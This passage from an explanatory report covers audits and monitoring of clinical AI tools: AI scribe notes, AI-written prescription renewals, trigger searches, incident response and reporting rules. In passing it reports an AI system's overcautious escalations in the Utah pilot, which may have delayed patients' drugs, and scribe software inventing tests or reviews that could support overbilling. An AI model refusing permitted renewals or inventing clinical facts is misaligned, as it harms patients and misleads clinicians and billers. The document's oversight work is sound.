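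The audit should cover both the draft and the signed note. *Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe*, a study of 49 visits at a South African hospital, graded the software's notes before any clinician had reviewed them, so its results describe the software alone. Errors in signed notes also depend on how well clinicians corrected the drafts. If auditors find 50 major errors in the drafts and 20 of them are still in the signed notes, the clinicians caught 60%. The group can therefore measure how often its clinicians catch real errors without adding errors deliberately.

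Some organisations ask clinicians to audit their own notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group that did so, and argues that independent validation is difficult because vendors keep their models secret. But an auditor can compare a note with a recording without knowing how the model works. Clinicians are also poorly placed to find errors they overlooked when signing.

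Each error needs a grade for possible harm and a person to deal with it. The clinician corrects the note and checks whether any prescription relied on it. The vendor learns the type of error and, where privacy rules allow, receives the relevant audio. When the vendor changes its instructions to the model, staff should test the new version on visits the vendor didn't use to make the change.

**Billing.** A false note can also lead to a false bill. Payment for most office visits in the United States depends on either the time the clinician spent or the complexity of the medical decisions, which includes the tests ordered and the handling of prescription drugs. An invented blood test, like those in Ontario, could therefore help justify a higher charge, as could a false statement that the doctor reviewed the patient's metformin.

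A billing auditor who reads only the note will find that it supports the charge, so the group should give its billing auditors some of the same 200 recordings and have them check that each item supporting the charge took place. A rise in average charges after clinicians start using a scribe is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove overbilling, because fuller notes may record work that clinicians used to do without billing for it.

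### What becomes impossible once recordings are gone

Many organisations delete recordings soon after the visit to protect patients' privacy. After that, an auditor can still find notes that contradict the orders, the laboratory results or each other, but she can't tell an invention from something the patient really said. She also can't detect an omission unless the patient remembers what was left out or it appears elsewhere in the chart, so the auditor would miss the woman's remark about ibuprofen.

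A saved transcript shows whether the note left something out. But if the software transcribed "metformin" as "metronidazole", the note will match the transcript, and comparing them won't reveal the error. Without the audio, the hospital also can't run a new version of the scribe on old visits or settle a dispute about what a doctor advised.

A hospital that doesn't want to keep every recording can choose its audit sample before deleting the rest. If it deletes audio after seven days, its software could pick visits at random each night and keep those recordings until the reviewers finish, provided patients have agreed to this. Keeping recordings of 200 out of 10,000 visits, or 2%, is enough to estimate how often the notes are wrong. But if a patient complains three months later, there is a 98% chance that nobody can check what she said.

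## What review after the fact can and cannot correct

A reviewer who finds a wrong prescription a month after the AI system issued it can't undo the doses the patient has already taken. Staff may still be able to change the patient's treatment, find others affected by the same fault, and stop the system from repeating it. A finding may be too late for one of these purposes but still useful for another.

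Suppose an update to the hospital group's drug database gives a new code to isosorbide, a nitrate taken daily to prevent chest pain. The table of drug interactions still has the old code, so the interaction check no longer recognises the drug. The AI system then renews sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, for a man whose cardiologist put him on isosorbide last month. Together the two drugs can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and the man faints after taking a sildenafil tablet that evening.

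A reviewer finds the renewal six days later. Staff phone the man, who still has tablets left. They search the records for others like him and find five more patients, three of whom have not yet taken a tablet. The group then corrects the table. The review did not prevent the man's fall, but it protected those three patients from the same risk, along with anyone the fault would have affected later.

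A monthly count of violations found doesn't measure the results that matter. It leaves out how many hours passed between the man's renewal and the phone call, what share of the affected patients staff found in their search, and whether the correction stopped the fault from producing violations.

### How soon the patient takes the drug

If the group issues prescriptions at an even rate and reviews them all at fixed intervals, a simple formula gives the chance that a review comes before the harm:

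chance = time from issue to harm ÷ length of the review cycle

If the harm takes longer to occur than the time between reviews, a review will always happen first. In the sildenafil case, about 12 hours passed between the renewal and when the patient took the tablet.

| Review cycle | Harm after 12 hours | Harm after 21 days | Harm after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Weekly | 7% | 100% | 100% |
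| Monthly | 2% | 70% | 100% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation and reach the patient at once. If staff need four hours to reach the patient, daily review has a 33% chance of preventing the first dose. If reviewers also recognise only 60% of violations, the chance falls to 20%, and if they also read only a random 10% of prescriptions, it falls to 2%. For an interaction this fast, the group has to rely on a check before the prescription is issued or on the pharmacist who dispenses the drug.

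A missed annual blood test usually leaves more time to correct the error. If the system renews metformin for a woman whose last kidney test was 13 months ago, she probably won't be harmed in the next few weeks, and staff can arrange the test. A monthly review reaches her case after about 15 days on average, when she has about 75 days left of a 90-day supply or 15 days left of a 30-day supply.

But when a test is missing, staff also can't tell which patients are in danger. The woman in the earlier example, whose eGFR had fallen to 24, was in hospital three weeks after her renewal. A monthly review would have had a 70% chance of falling within those three weeks. Staff could review overdue tests weekly for patients who are old, have had poor results before or take other drugs that strain the kidneys, and monthly for the rest.

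Utah plans to move from reviewing prescriptions before they are issued to reviewing them afterward. According to TechTarget, the physicians who questioned 9% of Doctronic's recommended renewals wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Those prescriptions were held until the physicians had an answer. In the next phase, the pharmacy would already have the prescription when a physician questioned it, and some patients would have started taking the drug. Most of the questioned renewals turned out to be acceptable, so a late answer would usually do no harm, but nobody could know in advance when it would.

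### What antibiotic reviews show about timing

Hospitals have compared the two kinds of review for antibiotics, which doctors often prescribe too broadly or for too long. Some hospitals require a doctor to get approval before starting certain antibiotics, while others have specialists review the treatment after it begins and advise the doctor to continue, change or stop it.

In *What Is the More Effective Antibiotic Stewardship Intervention*, Tamma, Avdic and colleagues (2016) compared these methods on four medical teams. For four months, two teams had to seek approval and the other two received later review and feedback. The teams then swapped. The trial ran from September 2013 to June 2014, and 1,508 of the patients received antibiotics. At least two clinicians trained in infectious diseases judged whether each treatment followed the hospital's guidelines.

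| Method | Did not follow guidelines on day 1 | Did not follow guidelines on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before prescribing | 34% | 41% |
| Review and feedback afterwards | 57% | 36% |

Prior approval gave far more patients a suitable antibiotic at the start. By day 3, the patients whose doctors received later feedback were slightly better off, likely because reviewers could check the prescription against laboratory cultures and the patient's progress. Later review also shortened treatment by about two days per patient. Antibiotic use fell when teams switched from approval to later review, but stopped falling when teams switched the other way. Healio's *Post-prescription review associated with fewer days of antibiotic therapy* (2016) reports that the researchers preferred to combine the methods, and to prioritize later review if a hospital lacked the resources for both.

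This was not a randomised trial and involved only four teams, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019) studied 2,692 patients and found that strict approval before treatment wasn't feasible in the participating hospitals. A looser form of approval was feasible but didn't reduce antibiotic use, whereas later review cut it by about 4% compared with earlier periods. Pharmacists recommended narrower or less treatment for 29.1% of patients under later review, compared with 13.0% under the looser approval scheme. They recommended a change of dose less often under later review, for 9.6% of patients compared with 15.9%.

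Later review works only if prescribers act on it. In Cosgrove's *Evaluation of postprescription review and feedback as a method of promoting rational antimicrobial use*, reviewers judged 390 of 1,429 antibiotic courses unjustified, and prescribers accepted the advice for 260 of these. The other 130 patients, a third of those with a known problem, did not benefit from its discovery. The effect may also depend on continued reviewing. In *Impact of a post-prescription audit and feedback antimicrobial stewardship intervention on inappropriate carbapenem prescribing*, specialists visited prescribers at the bedside for six months. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 11% in the first month. It also rose suddenly by 14.9%, presumably when the visits ended.

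Antibiotics that patients take home are a closer match for AI-written renewals, but the results of auditing them are less encouraging. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (Livorsi, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which ten hospitals began auditing these prescriptions one after another, in random order. Teams of specialists reviewed patients on antibiotics who were due to go home within 48 hours. The teams believed prescribers had accepted 90% of their 1,578 recommendations. Yet across 21,842 admissions, the share of patients sent home with antibiotics was 21.9% before the audits and 21.8% during them, and the courses were no shorter.

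The audits did improve prescribing for selected patients with uncomplicated infections, but they probably reached too few people to change the totals. Each hospital gave feedback on only about five patients a week, and the teams worked on weekdays, while a fifth of patients left at weekends. Auditors of AI-written prescriptions therefore can't infer from a high acceptance rate for reviewers' advice that prescribing has improved overall.

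The antibiotic evidence also transfers only partly for three other reasons. First, a nurse gives a hospital patient each dose, so the team can change the drug on day 3 and know that the change took effect. If the patient is at home with 90 days of tablets, the team has to reach them by phone to make the change. Second, new information arrives soon after an antibiotic starts, so a later reviewer has more to go on than an earlier one. For a renewal, the important facts usually exist already, and waiting adds little. Third, between 34% and 57% of the antibiotic treatments broke guidelines, so reviewers found problems constantly, while the hospital group's reviewers find one in every 1,000 prescriptions.

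AI has one advantage here, because a correction to its rules or data applies to every later prescription, whereas specialists have to persuade doctors one at a time. But a reviewer's disagreement doesn't change the system by itself, so somebody has to trace the cause and correct it.

### Why the chart understates harm

The man who fainted may never appear in the hospital group's figures. If an ambulance takes him to another organisation's hospital, his chart at the group still shows an uneventful renewal. If he goes to one of the group's own emergency departments, the doctor may attribute the fainting to dehydration. Even if the diagnosis is correct, it is recorded separately from the sildenafil renewal, and nothing links the two.

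Joyce and colleagues write that gaps in training and communication can lead staff to overlook safety events involving AI or attribute them to something else. A nurse who doesn't know that an AI system renewed the sildenafil, for example, has no reason to mention the AI in her report. Frequent software updates can also change the risks.

An AI company outside the hospital sees even less of what happens to patients. The agreement published by the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring its activities but requires it to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of. If no patient, pharmacist or hospital tells the company about an adverse outcome, it can accurately report that it knows of none.

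Prescriptions that patients never collect also make harm look rarer than it is. *Are prior auths blocking patients from their meds?* (Shryock, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of patients don't pick up a new prescription the first time, and that clinicians often don't learn of this in time. The share is probably lower for renewals of drugs people already take. But if 25% of patients never collected a drug, and 3% of those who did were harmed, dividing the injuries by all prescriptions would give a harm rate of 2.25%.

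Refused renewals leave the least trace. In the Utah pilot, physicians considered nearly a third of the system's escalations overcautious. If one of those patients gives up waiting, runs out of a blood thinner, and has a stroke, the audit log will show a cautious decision that complied with policy, and an audit of issued prescriptions won't include him.

Evidence from insurance suggests that such delays can harm patients. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) describes a review of studies on insurers' requirement that doctors get approval before a drug is covered. Patients with atrial fibrillation whose access to blood thinners was restricted had a higher risk of stroke or bleeding. Eleven studies in behavioural health linked the requirement to interrupted treatment and more relapses. An AI system's escalation differs from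 an insurer's refusal because a physician should take over the escalated case quickly, and the hospital group can measure how long that takes.

To find missing outcomes, staff can search insurance claims or a regional data exchange, where the law allows, for emergency visits, admissions and deaths in the 30 days after each patient's request. The search should include patients whose requests were refused. For those patients, staff should also check whether a pharmacy dispensed the drug on any prescriber's order within two weeks, and phone a sample of those with no dispensing record.

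Raw numbers from this search will look alarming, because many people who take blood thinners go to hospital for unrelated reasons. The group needs to compare them with the numbers for similar patients whose renewals clinicians handled. Even then, the AI system will look safer than it is if healthier patients are more likely to use it.

### Searching records for signs of harm

A trigger tool is a list of clues that something may have gone wrong, such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. Reviewers look for these clues in the chart and, when they find one, read further to decide whether the patient was harmed. This takes much less time than reading every chart in full.

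*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) tested the best-known version on 795 records of adult patients from three large American hospitals in October 2004. Non-physician reviewers searched the charts for triggers, and physicians then examined the cases. Harm meant an unintended physical injury from medical care that needed extra monitoring, treatment or a hospital stay, or that caused death.

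The researchers compared the tool with each hospital's voluntary reporting system and with the federal Patient Safety Indicators, which search the diagnosis codes recorded at discharge. American Medical News (2011) gives the results by severity.

| Harm to the patient | Trigger tool | Patient Safety Indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needing treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
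| Temporary, with a longer hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needing life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

Voluntary reports accounted for about 1% of the 393 events found. They included none of the deaths or cases that needed life-saving treatment, so staff overlook serious injuries as well as minor ones. The totals for the three methods add up to exactly 393, but it is unclear whether the methods never found the same event or the researchers credited each shared event to only one method.

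At one hospital, a separate team also reviewed everything known about the patients. The trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients this review found had been harmed, the safety indicators 5.8% and voluntary reports none. All three hospitals had well-developed safety programmes. The data are more than 20 years old, and staff may report more now, but the gap is so large that a low number of voluntary reports should not reassure anyone. Classen and colleagues add that even their combined total was probably too low, because they could find only the harm that someone had recorded.

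The hospital group could build a trigger search for its AI-written prescriptions. For each renewal, software would check the next 30 days for a sharp fall in kidney function, a dangerous potassium level, treatment for bleeding, a record of fainting or an order to stop the renewed drug. A pharmacist would then read each flagged chart to judge whether the drug caused the problem and whether the prescription broke a rule. These are separate questions, because a patient can react badly to a renewal that followed every rule. Classen's reviewers didn't consider whether an injury was preventable.

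Fully automatic searches tend to produce more false alarms. Classen and colleagues also tested an expanded set of diagnosis codes, which identified 46.6% of harmed patients but also flagged about 10% of unharmed patients. At that rate, a search of 20,000 patients would wrongly flag nearly 2,000. The group would do better to start with a few specific triggers, such as an emergency dose of vitamin K for someone on warfarin.

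Trigger tools can't find violations that did no harm. If only three of the group's 20 monthly violations leave a sign of injury in the chart, even a perfect trigger search will miss the other 17. Trigger tools are still useful because they find serious cases that a random sample would probably miss, and they start from what happened to the patient rather than from the reviewer's opinion of the prescription.

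### What to do after finding one violation

When a reviewer confirms the sildenafil violation, a clinician should contact the man first, because he could take another tablet that night. Staff then phone the pharmacy to cancel any remaining refills. They can also send an electronic cancellation, but not every pharmacy's software processes these messages.

The advice depends on the violation. The man should stop taking sildenafil. The woman with the overdue kidney test should usually have the test and keep taking metformin until the result arrives. Stopping a blood thinner or some heart drugs suddenly can be more dangerous than the original mistake, so automatically telling every affected patient to stop would be a bad idea.

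While the clinician makes these calls, technical staff should suspend any automatic deletion of logs and copy the log entries, the drug database and the interaction table as they stood when the system issued the renewal. If the vendor corrects the table first, it may be impossible to show why the check passed.

A search for patients who take sildenafil with isosorbide finds the five others. But the fault lies in the new code, so the interaction check will also have missed isosorbide's interactions with other drugs, and the same update may have changed the codes of other products. Clinicians who write prescriptions themselves may depend on the same table, so staff should search their orders too. The search should also list possible cases, such as patients whose medication history was unavailable. Staff can then contact patients in order of how soon they are likely to take their next dose.

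A near miss calls for the same search. If a pharmacist had refused to dispense the sildenafil, the man would have been safe, but the other five patients would have been in just as much danger. Joyce and colleagues point out that near misses are often more common than injuries, which makes them a good source of early warnings.

**Suspending or restricting the system.** Once staff know the cause, they can restrict the affected part of the system. If the group issues 200 renewals a month of sildenafil and similar drugs, and each takes three minutes to review, sending them all to clinicians adds about 20 minutes of work a day. Stopping the whole system would send clinicians about 670 prescriptions a day, which would take more than 33 hours to review. Some patients would run out of their drugs while they waited.

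If staff don't know the cause, they can't tell which prescriptions are safe, so a full return to pre-issue review is easier to justify. Joyce and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will trigger a pause and preparing a substitute workflow so that care can continue while the tool is offline. The Insider reports that Utah restricted Doctronic rather than suspending it, removing drugs from the list after safety complaints.

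**Reporting.** The group should tell the patients, its own leadership and the vendor what happened. Other hospitals that use the same database may have the same fault, and they can't look for it until someone warns them. Duke Health's procedure is a good model for the internal report. A clinical reviewer records the severity, the cause, the steps taken and the potential for harm, even when no harm occurred. Duke keeps a separate list of concerns that aren't safety events, such as awkward workflows, and tracks the frequency and severity of problems for each AI tool and location.

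Before restoring normal operation, staff should rerun the six known cases and confirm that the system now blocks them. They should also test other nitrates, and patients who take sildenafil without a nitrate, because a correction that blocks every patient would pass a test made up only of dangerous cases. Clinicians can then spend a few weeks reviewing every new renewal of these drugs before it is issued. A few weeks without violations can't establish that they have become very rare, but the review can show whether this fault is still common.

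### What hospitals must monitor and report

Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, recommends that hospitals name who is responsible for monitoring each AI tool, test its performance regularly, compare its outputs with known answers and check that it uses current data. It also recommends that they have a process for reporting adverse events and recurring errors to their leaders and vendors, and that they update the governing board on how AI is performing.

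Monitoring should depend on risk, so a hospital should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than those that help with administration or documentation. By that standard, AI-written prescriptions should be among the outputs it monitors most closely. But the guidance doesn't say how often to check them, how many to review or how quickly to act on a violation, so a hospital that reviewed 50 prescriptions a year could claim to follow it.

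Joint Commission and CHAI ask hospitals to treat unsafe AI recommendations, biased outputs and serious failures after an update as they would any other patient-safety event. Staff record the event in the hospital's existing system, and the hospital may send details, without identifying the patient, to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects confidential reports from many hospitals and looks for patterns.

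This outside reporting is voluntary, partly because Joint Commission and CHAI want to avoid regulation that might discourage innovation. Confidentiality may well encourage hospitals to share embarrassing mistakes, but Classen's results suggest that voluntary reports measure how often harm occurs very poorly. The reports can alert other hospitals to the isosorbide code, but measuring the rate of harm requires a trigger search or an audit sample.

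Hospitals must report some incidents if the AI system counts as a medical device. Under FDA rules, a hospital that learns a device may have contributed to a patient's death must tell the agency and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer by the same deadline. Many AI tools are not regulated devices, so a hospital should find out which rules apply before an incident occurs.

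Later national guidance has mostly remained voluntary. Joint Commission now offers a certification for hospitals that can show suitable governance, safeguards, monitoring and training, according to 24x7 Magazine. The certification could show that a hospital has a monitoring process, but not how many violations the process catches. KHI's guide of August 2026 suggests that hospitals might start with the core of an AI policy and phase in procedures such as incident reporting. That may be reasonable for scheduling software, but a hospital whose AI system issues prescriptions needs a working procedure on the first day, because a violation could reach a patient that same day.

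Utah's terms for Nolla Health are much stricter. They allow 24 hours to report a severe adverse event and require an automatic return to full physician review. A hospital could write the same terms into its vendor contracts. It would also need to specify when the 24 hours begin, for example when any employee of either organisation first learns of the event, so that a slow internal investigation doesn't postpone the deadline.
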